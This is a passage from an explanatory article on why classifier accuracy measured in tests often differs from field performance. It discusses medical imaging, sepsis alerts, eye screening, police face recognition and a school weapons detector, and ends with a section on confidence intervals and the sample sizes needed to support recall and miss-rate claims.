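If DenseNet-121's true AUROC were 0.893 at both sites, α + β would need to be 0.16 to produce the measured 0.829 at NIH. If about one in six positive labels at NIH were wrong, that alone would account for the difference.

That error rate is plausible. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two other public datasets with software-generated labels. Each radiologist agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels. Rare findings were much more common in the sample than in the full datasets, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so the rate at which they disagreed with the labels overstates the software's error rate.

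Cleaner labels may not explain the whole rise, because the Hanoi set contains only adults X-rayed from back to front, whose images may be easier to classify. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the models work better in Vietnam than at their original sites.

### When ranking fails too

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven kinds of network on each of four public datasets and tested every model on all four. They used only back-to-front X-rays and sorted them into six categories, including "no finding". These are the macro AUROCs for DenseNet-161, often the best network on its home data:

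| Training data | CheXpert (Stanford) | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | PadChest (Spain) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CheXpert | **0.848** | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | **0.879** | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | **0.921** | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | **0.944** |

The NIH-trained model barely beat the 0.5 of random guessing at Stanford, where Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121, also trained at NIH, scored 0.824.

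The two studies used different findings and different Stanford labels, but poor labels can't explain a gap this large, because the Stanford-trained model scored 0.848 on the same labels on which the NIH-trained model scored 0.516. Training details probably matter a lot. Of two closely related networks trained on CheXpert, ResNet50 had an AUROC of 0.590 on PadChest and ResNet101 had 0.880. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network once per dataset, with one random seed, so I would not treat any single figure in the table as a measure of how much performance drops at a new hospital.

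Their thresholds also failed, but mostly in the opposite direction from the edema threshold at Stanford. A ResNet50 trained on NIH data had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR, so it flagged nearly everything. Its AUROC there was 0.664, so its scores still distinguished positive from negative images to some extent, but that information was lost when the threshold was applied. A hospital can't assume that a threshold set elsewhere will flag too many cases rather than too few.

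The images differ enough between datasets for a network to identify which dataset an image came from. Rafferty and Rajan trained a DenseNet-161 to do this, and its average sensitivity was 98.5%, even though all the X-rays used the same view. Differences in scanners, processing or printed text could have helped the network.

Performance also depends on the mix of patients. On CheXpert, the Stanford-trained DenseNet-161 had an AUROC of 0.883 for patients aged 40 to 64 but 0.597 for those under 40. A hospital with younger patients could therefore see worse results even with the same equipment.

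Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, also found that image models did worse on MIMIC-CXR patients who were at higher risk before the X-ray, as estimated from notes from earlier hospital stays. Performance also fell substantially when they compared positive and negative cases with nearly equal prior risk. The models may have been partly recognising high-risk patients instead of disease, though Wang and colleagues can't rule out that high-risk cases are harder to tell apart. Either way, a clinic that treats mostly high-risk patients shouldn't expect the models to reach their average score.

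### Is the better model at home also better elsewhere?

Even if a home test can't predict the score at a new site, it might still identify the best model. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on its home test against its accuracy on data from elsewhere, and on most datasets the points lay close to a straight line:

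Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) + b

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder, and makes the pattern straighter. The constants a and b depend on the two datasets.

The line explained 99.6% of the variation (R²) across 219 ImageNet models tested on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set. It explained 98.4% across 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

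Accuracy can fall a lot on a new test even when models' home and new scores lie close to a line, as the drops of more than 10 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test show. That close fit is still a reason to choose the model with the higher home score.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, R² was 0.881 for models that had first trained on ImageNet but 0.536 for models trained from scratch. The starkest exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for tumour detection. Models that were 95% accurate at the home hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate at a new one, which stained and scanned its slides differently. Chance level on this task is 50%, so a model that scored well at home could be useless at the new hospital. Varying the training images more heavily reduced the spread but did not remove it.

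### Where the better model does worse

One model can be more accurate than another on average at a new site but less accurate on a large group of cases there. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B at the original site. At a new site, A is right on 80% of 5,000 ordinary images and B on 70%, but on 1,000 night images A is right on 30% and B on 50%. Overall, A is still more accurate, at 71.7% compared with 66.7% for B.

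In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for groups like the night images. In one experiment, they trained 2,980 models to recognise animals in photographs from three camera traps, then tested them on 6,122 photographs from a fourth. Across the models, accuracy at the three original cameras had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy at the fourth.

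They recorded which models classified each new photograph correctly, then used an optimisation program to choose 1,000 photographs that made the correlation between accuracy at home and accuracy on the chosen photographs as low as possible. The resulting correlation was −0.77, so models that did better at home tended to do worse on these photographs. The photographs left out resembled the training data and showed centred animals in daylight, while the selected ones included half-hidden animals and infrared images.

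The obvious objection is that anyone who selects images to reverse a trend will find a reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues ran several controls:

| Photographs from the new camera | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 6,122 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| The 1,000 most often misclassified | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| The 1,000 selected | −0.77 | −0.22 |

The random sample shows that using a smaller set isn't enough to reverse the trend. Selecting only for difficulty, as with the most misclassified photographs, produces little correlation, positive or negative.

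The main defence against the objection is that the researchers used some models to choose the photographs and others to calculate the correlations. A reversal due only to the quirks of the first group should have disappeared in the second. Because related models could share quirks, the researchers also split the models so that each family of networks was entirely in one group. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusion held. The method also does not find a large reversal in every dataset. On PACS, which tests whether models can recognise objects in sketches, the largest set with a correlation of −0.3 or below had only 250 of 3,929 images.

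These controls test held-out models on the same selected photographs. They show that new models tend to fail in the same way on those photographs, but not that the next 1,000 infrared photographs would give the same result. The researchers also tried to describe the selected images automatically, which produced phrases such as "frost" and "motion blur", but they found this approach unreliable.

The camera-trap result is also weaker than −0.77 suggests. The rank correlation, which extreme models affect less, was −0.22 with a standard error of 0.18, so the true value could easily be zero. With 1,500 selected photographs, the rank correlation was a clearer −0.54.

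The evidence from chest X-rays is stronger. Across all 71,433 X-rays from a new hospital, the correlation between home and outside accuracy was 0.85. On a selected 50,000 of them (70%), it was −0.83, and the rank correlation was −0.87. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers one possible explanation. It shows that noisy data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated, and chest X-ray datasets do have noisy labels.

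Miller and colleagues' line is still useful to someone who cares about average accuracy across a site, but it is a poor basis for choosing a pedestrian detector. A carmaker needs to know which model is better at night as well as overall.

### Change over time

A classifier can also get worse over time at the same site. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a fraud detector over four successive periods without retraining it. Its F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and its area under the precision-recall curve fell by 46%.

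Part of the fall in F1 coincided with a drop in the fraud rate from 3.49% to 3.13%, but the lower rate explains little of it. If precision and recall both started at 0.27, a drop of that size would by itself lower F1 only to about 0.26. In the last period, the best retrained model had an F1 of 0.22, compared with 0.20 for the original. Most of the decline therefore affected newer models too, perhaps because the later fraud was harder to detect.

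Comparing old and new models on the same cases is a good way to separate these effects. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which studies the prediction of suicide attempts from health records, defines an ageing effect for a model trained Δ years before the target year t:

Ageing effect = (AUC of a model trained in year t − AUC of a model trained in year t − Δ) / AUC of the model trained in year t

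Both models are scored on year t's patients, so a year with harder cases doesn't make the old model look as if it has aged. Applying the same formula to the fraud detector's F1 gives an ageing effect of about 9%, although the raw F1 fell by about a quarter.

Some classifiers' performance changes little over time. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) tested a model that grades prostate cancer on tissue samples from 1998 to 2015. Its agreement with the reference grades stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 in five successive periods, on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger disagreements lower the score more. For samples from a single region, agreement was 0.88, 0.90 and 0.86, with no steady trend. Tissue probably changes less over the years than the tactics of fraudsters, who have a reason to change them.

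Clothing and hairstyles change as well. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested image classifiers on photographs from years after their training data ended. The models with the largest lead on familiar years lost accuracy fastest, apparently because they relied on details specific to those years. A lead measured at launch may therefore shrink, though the leading model won't necessarily fall behind.

### New sensors, weather and light

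A new camera, fog or darkness can change every image at once. When Miller and colleagues added synthetic fog to small photographs, accuracy on the original test set still predicted which models would do best, with an R² of 0.990. The R² was 0.940 for changes in brightness. This relationship did not hold for random pixel noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

Synthetic fog only roughly approximates real fog, and the camera-trap results suggest that real changes in lighting can affect some models much more than others. Neither experiment involved roads, so a carmaker can't use them to predict how many pedestrians a detector will miss in the dark and has to measure that with its own cameras.

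Sensors can also change without anyone replacing them. *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting disease from breath samples, uses an electronic nose whose readings drift as its sensors age, become contaminated or are used in different surroundings. A random split would hide this drift, so the benchmark uses different weeks for training and testing. A comparable test for a car would use recordings from cameras that have spent a year or two on the road and have scratched lenses and worn seals.

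When a carmaker replaces a camera, it can mount the old and new cameras side by side and drive the same route once. Both cameras record the same pedestrians in the same light, and annotators can label each scene for both. Any large difference in recall must come from the camera. This is much harder to establish if the carmaker introduces the new camera in a new city.

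## What have measurements of deployed classifiers found?

Retrospective tests at new hospitals use stored images that researchers select and label afterwards. A deployed classifier handles whatever inputs arrive, using a preset threshold, and people then decide what to do with its output. When several teams measured classifiers under these conditions, some systems did as well as in earlier tests or better, and others did so badly that the operator reset the threshold or switched the system off.

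### Breast screening in London and Sweden

In the UK, two specialists read every screening mammogram, and Google has developed an AI system that could replace one of them. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues first tested it on stored mammograms from 115,973 women, most of whom had attended screening in 2015 or 2016 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). Measured against every cancer that doctors found within 39 months, sensitivity was 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the first human reader. Specificity was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the human.

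The researchers then ran a silent trial at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, in which the AI processed live cases but nobody acted on its outputs. They had set the AI's thresholds using older images from the same two screening services. After about two weeks, it was clear that the AI would have called back far too many women for further tests, so they made the thresholds stricter.

| Share of women called back | Service 1 | Service 2 |
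|---|---:|---:|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, stricter threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AI ranked cases as well on the new images as on the old, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both. The adjustment was meant to bring the AI within two percentage points of the human reader, but it did so only for Service 1.

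Kelly and colleagues blame several changes over the years between the two sets of images. One was new equipment. In the retrospective test, the AI had already called back 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% for an older model. Few of the stored images came from the newer machine, so this hardly affected the overall result. Human readers had also become more specific, especially at Service 2.

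The London trial gave a good measure of callbacks but a poor measure of missed cancers. It included only 73 cancers, all found by the normal screening process. A cancer that both human readers missed would still be unknown, so if the AI flagged it, the trial would count a false alarm. Measured sensitivity also depends heavily on which cancers are counted. On the stored mammograms, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1% for all cancers found within 39 months but 91.3% for those found at the screening itself.

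A silent trial also can't show whether radiologists do better with the software. The MASAI trial in Sweden could, because it randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial program. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the program sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists decision support.

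*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reported earlier tests of Transpara on stored images. The version used in MASAI gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had detected, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next.

In the first MASAI analysis, which covered 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In a later analysis, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, or 29% more, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

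The trial also counted interval cancers, because more detections don't necessarily mean fewer missed cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial only needed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse. Sensitivity was 6.7 points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

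This is the strongest favourable result among the field studies here, because the researchers randomly chose which women got the AI and followed up the missed cancers. But the study compared radiologists working with and without the AI, so Transpara's sensitivity without radiologists can't be calculated from it.

### Sepsis alerts in four US health systems

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs and can be fatal, but early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that warns staff when a patient seems to be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Outside tests then found AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

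Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version during live use in four health systems, over 227,091 hospital visits, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. For each health system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

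| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new model ranked patients about as well as Epic had reported, or better, except in Michigan, where it did slightly worse. It also beat the old model, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. All four health systems had first tuned the new model on their own past patients, so the study can't show how it would do in a hospital that skipped this step.

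A hospital that knew only the AUROC would still have had little idea how many false alarms to expect. For every patient correctly flagged, between three and seven got a false alarm. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds differed too much for one hospital to safely copy another's.

The 60% figure also overstates the model's sensitivity. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Those patients had sepsis, and the model gave no usable warning. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity from 60% to about 42% in Michigan, and to about 54% at Emory.

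Cases were labeled by a rule applied to patient records, without a doctor reviewing each one. The rule counted a case as sepsis if organ function had worsened and staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. This makes the measurement partly circular, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics. The patient then counts as a positive case, and the model looks more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the recorded sepsis rate didn't change when the new model was introduced and staff had already been getting alerts from the old one.

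### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Doctors can catch it early from photographs of the eye, but Thailand has far too few specialists to read them all. Google built a classifier to read them. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that the classifier found 97% of the Thai cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for human graders. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders. All 25,326 images in that test were good enough to grade.

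Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's system for screening eye photographs. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Its designers had made it reject poor images to protect its accuracy, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy.

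The system still did well on the images it accepted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a live trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, in which a panel of retina specialists decided the correct answers. The system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease. The specialists who checked its work during the trial had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity.

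An earlier test on stored Thai images had measured the same thing and found a sensitivity of 95.0% in one round of screening and 90.1% in the next, so the live sensitivity was about what one would expect. Specificity in the earlier test was 98%, so false alarms were somewhat more common in the field.

The best evidence about long-term use comes from India, where the system had screened more than 600,000 patients. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined random samples drawn about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, totaling 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Three ophthalmologists graded each image. Because the samples included patients whom the system had cleared, they could reveal misses as well as false alarms.

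| Condition | Share of gradable images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 3.7% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 50.7% |
| Any sight-threatening disease | 10.1% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 67.9% |

The system rated four of the severe cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral. Its results match or beat the Thai results, but the study left out images on which the three ophthalmologists couldn't agree, and those were probably among the hardest.

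The system still called 20.9% of the images ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. Among patients over 60, it called about a third ungradable. The published counts imply that it also classed roughly a dozen of the 146 images with severe disease as ungradable. Those patients weren't missed, because an ungradable result leads to a referral, but the classifier had not recognised their disease. If ungradable results counted as misses, sensitivity for severe disease would be about 89%.

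A different product did much worse in India. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier sold by Zeiss on photographs that field workers took in people's homes, with handheld cameras and without eye drops to widen the pupils. Its developers had trained it on photographs taken through widened pupils. Human graders provided the reference grades for 20,489 eyes, and senior ophthalmologists settled disagreements.

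| True class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Needs referral | 29.6% | 62.7% | 0.402 |
| Doesn't need referral | 92.6% | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| Ungradable | 58.6% | 65.1% | 0.617 |

These rates imply an overall accuracy of about 81%. But about 80% of the eyes didn't need referral, so a program that never recommended referral would have been nearly as accurate. Tests of similar systems on clinic photographs had typically found a sensitivity of around 90%.

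Some of the eyes that needed referral went to hospital anyway because the classifier labelled them ungradable, but it still referred only 72.1% of the eyes that were either diseased or ungradable. Nunez do Rio and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to image quality, which varied a lot between sites. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the classifier, because the graders could look at every photograph of an eye, while the classifier was given only those centred on one part of the retina. The graders agreed only moderately with each other.

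### Police face recognition

Live face recognition cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. Laboratory testers know who walked past, so they can count both false alerts and the people the system missed. Police on a street know only about the alerts, so they can't count the people it missed.

London's Metropolitan Police reports a false alert rate of 0.0003% across more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. This is a false-positive rate, not the share of alerts that were wrong.

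In a London trial, police scanned 470,000 faces with fixed cameras in Croydon and recorded one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* reports that the cameras led to 170 arrests in six months. If each arrest followed a correct alert, precision was above 99%.

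The British Transport Police got a similar false-positive rate in a trial at railway stations. Partway through, they had scanned 330,000 faces and received one false alert and no correct ones, so precision was zero at that point (Big Brother Watch, *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the full trial scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000 without leading directly to any arrests. The alerts alone can't show whether hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations or the cameras missed those who did.

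The official records have the same gap. For each deployment, the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the threshold, the true and false alerts and the estimated number of faces, but not the number of wanted people the system missed. In Ilford on 6 January, for example, the system scanned about 18,285 faces and raised 12 alerts, all correct. According to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, Sussex Police has called its system "100 percent" accurate because none of 61 alerts was false, but that figure measures only precision.

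The false alerts may also fall unevenly across racial groups. Eight of the ten in the Met's annual report involved black people, which the force says is not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what proportion of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more false alerts involving black people about 5% of the time. If 30% were, it would do so about once in 600.

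### The weapons detector at Hempfield

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off an AI weapons detector in November 2026 because it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The system, Wi-AI, uses sensors near the entrances to measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals.

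The hoped-for accuracy was 95%, which might have made Wi-AI the school's main security system. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station. Skip Smith, chief executive of CurvePoint, which makes Wi-AI, said Hempfield had been a site for testing and evaluation "rather than an operational deployment". He blamed "environmental challenges" for the poor reliability. The district will get its money back, and the school is keeping its older walk-through detector.

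Smith has a point, because a trial is meant to show whether a detector works, and Hempfield had agreed to help train the system. The case is therefore weak evidence about finished products. It is also hard to compare with the others, because "not near 95%" doesn't give a false-alarm rate or show whether the detector would have detected a real gun.

The accuracy target was a poor one. If 2,000 students arrived one morning and none had a weapon, a detector with 95% accuracy would raise 100 false alarms. A detector that was switched off would be 100% accurate that morning, even though it could not detect a weapon.

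### Refused inputs, late alerts and misplaced trust

Misclassification causes only some of the failures in use. Suppose the road classifier warns a driver about pedestrians, and the car encounters 100 of them. The software rejects the images of 10 because they are too dark. It detects 54 of the other 90, or 60%. Nine of those warnings come too late for the driver to brake, and the driver, who is used to false alarms, ignores another five. The car stops in time for 40 people. The developer could honestly report a recall of 60% on the accepted images, or 54% on all of them, but neither figure would include the 14 failures from late or ignored warnings.

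Late alerts are a known problem with sepsis models. The old Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had begun treatment. To check the new model for this problem, Wong and colleagues measured how many hours its correct alerts came before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The median was 7.1 hours in Michigan but only 1.4 at Emory. In Oregon it was 3.4 hours, but at least a quarter of the correct alerts came practically no earlier than that first sign.

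In Thailand the delay came from the internet connection, because the system had to upload each image. One nurse said the clinic had screened only 10 patients in its first two hours. In the London mammogram trial, by contrast, the AI's reading was typically ready 18 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading took two days.

Staff may start to ignore real alarms if too many are false. The sepsis model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours lowers the number considerably, but most of the remaining alerts are still false. The study didn't measure how often staff ignored alerts or whether fewer patients died.

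Police have tended to make the opposite mistake and trust the software too much. Britain's police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know that face recognition matches from stored images were leads to follow up, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied on matches too heavily and took inappropriate action. Some users also uploaded photographs that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes software errors more likely. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes wrongful arrests in Florida after police treated possible matches as probable cause.

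As in Roseville, checks by officers can limit the harm from false alerts. The Met recorded 12 false alerts from its live cameras in a year and says none led to an arrest because trained officers review every alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, software connected to the security cameras mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun, and police handcuffed a 16-year-old. The software made the same kind of mistake as Hempfield's, but the armed response made it dangerous. Four students have since sued, alleging that police wrongly detained them, according to WHP 580's *High School Students Sue Over AI System That Flagged Doritos Bag* (2026).

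### Why there is no typical gap

Published cases can't show how much performance a classifier usually loses between the test and the field, because most operators publish nothing. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new Epic model, but the study by Wong and colleagues covered nine. The US regulator cleared the first AI device for diabetic retinopathy in 2018. Brant and colleagues believe that their report, seven years later, was the first large one on how any approved eye-disease AI performed after deployment.

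Published results are a skewed sample. Reporters cover a school's detector that mistakes snacks for guns, or Roseville's misread licence plates, and have no reason to cover a detector that works. Makers have the opposite incentive and can choose which results to release. Google employees helped to write the studies of its systems in Thailand, India and London, though Google did publish the awkward findings from the Thai clinics, so it doesn't release only good results. Hospitals that can run a careful validation may also be better than others at setting up the software. A system that fails a silent trial may never be deployed, and would then be missing from measurements of deployed systems.

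Complete publication would help a lot, but there still wouldn't be one typical gap between test and field performance, because its size depends on the metric. In the London trial, the AI's AUROC had not dropped, but on the same mammograms it would have called back three times as many women at one service as the human reader did.

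## How many examples of each class does a claim need?

A large test can still include too few examples of one class to measure its recall precisely. The silent trial of breast screening in London included only 73 cancers, and the road classifier's 10,000 test images include only 100 pedestrians. Adding 90,000 images of clear road would make the accuracy figure more precise but would not make pedestrian recall any less uncertain, because recall for a class is calculated only from examples of that class.

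### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if many teams each tested the classifier on their own 100 pedestrians, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true recall.

The Wilson interval consists of every true recall that is reasonably compatible with the result. If the true recall is p, the observed recall p̂ in n independent cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time, p̂ falls within z = 1.96 standard deviations of p. Solving for the two values of p at exactly that distance from p̂ gives the ends of the interval:

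[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For pedestrians, p̂ is 0.60 and n is 100, which gives 0.596 ± 0.094, or about 50% to 69%.

| Score | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 9,820 / 10,000 | 98.2% | 97.9% to 98.4% |
| Clear-road recall | 8,910 / 9,000 | 99.0% | 98.8% to 99.2% |
| Vehicle recall | 850 / 900 | 94.4% | 92.8% to 95.8% |
| Pedestrian recall | 60 / 100 | 60.0% | 50.2% to 69.1% |
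| Pedestrian precision | 60 / 75 | 80.0% | 69.6% to 87.5% |

For precision, n is the number of times the classifier predicted the class.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. To measure a recall near 60% to within 5 percentage points, a team needs about 370 pedestrians. To measure it to within 1 point, the team needs about 9,200. If pedestrians appear in 1 of every 100 images and the team labels images at random, it needs to label about 37,000 images for the first target and 920,000 for the second.

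Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It gives nearly the same answer for the 100 pedestrians but fails when the sample is small or the proportion is close to 0% or 100%. If a classifier finds 10 of 10 cyclists, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, conclude that the usual textbook advice on when the Wald interval is safe "cannot be trusted". For small samples they recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval.

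A confidence interval can be reliable but still too wide to be useful. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) fitted smooth distributions to the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks. They treated those distributions as the truth, drew thousands of artificial test sets from each, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With only ten cases, Wilson's interval for accuracy typically contained the true value close to 95% of the time, but it was about 50 percentage points wide.

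Confidence intervals mainly reflect the amount of data and show little about whether the data are representative, as Marconi and Cabitza (2025) point out in *Show and tell*. If half the pedestrians in the field appear after dark, the interval of 50% to 69% still applies only to the mostly daylit mix in the test.

### Ten frames of the same person

The Wilson formula assumes that the 100 pedestrian images are independent. Suppose instead that they show 10 people, with 10 frames of each. Let m be the number of frames per person and r the correlation between the classifier's results on two frames of the same person. If r is 0, the results are unrelated, and if r is 1, the classifier finds each person in all of their frames or in none.

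Write σ² for the variance of the result on a single frame. The number of one person's frames in which the classifier succeeds then has this variance:

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Independent frames would give mσ². The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is called the design effect, and Baygin and colleagues divide by it to correct for grouped cases.

With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 100 frames are equivalent to about 18 independent images. Using n = 18.2 in the Wilson formula widens the interval to 38–79%.

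Filming the same people for longer barely helps. With 100 frames of each of the 10 people instead of 10, the 1,000 frames would count as 19.8 independent images, and no number of frames could bring the total above 20. One frame each of 100 different people would count as 100 independent images.

r is also uncertain, and ten people are too few to estimate it well. The interval would be 44% to 74% if r were 0.2 and 34% to 82% if it were 0.8. André and colleagues left clustered data out of their experiments, but they warn that ignoring the clustering generally makes intervals too narrow.

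### When the test finds no misses

Suppose a better classifier finds every pedestrian in its test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n. This is the "rule of three". If a classifier detects all 100 pedestrians in a test, a team can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3%.

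To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07, so the team needs 299 independent pedestrians and no misses. A single miss raises the requirement considerably:

| Claim about the miss rate | Pedestrians needed with no misses | Pedestrians needed with one miss | Images to label for no misses, at 1 pedestrian per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | about 300,000 |
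| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 3 million |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | about 30 million |

The same arithmetic is used to estimate how many miles a car must drive to show that it is safe. These limits are one-sided and put the whole 5% risk on the dangerous side, whereas the Wilson intervals above split it between the two ends.

The team has to fix the number of cases in advance and count every attempt. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test. If the team tried it on ten fresh sets of 299 pedestrians and reported only the best result, it would have a 40% chance of reporting a pass.

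A good classifier can easily fail such a test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit, it would detect all 299 pedestrians only 22% of the time. With a rate of 0.1%, it would do so 74% of the time. A team that expects a few misses should plan a larger test that allows for them.

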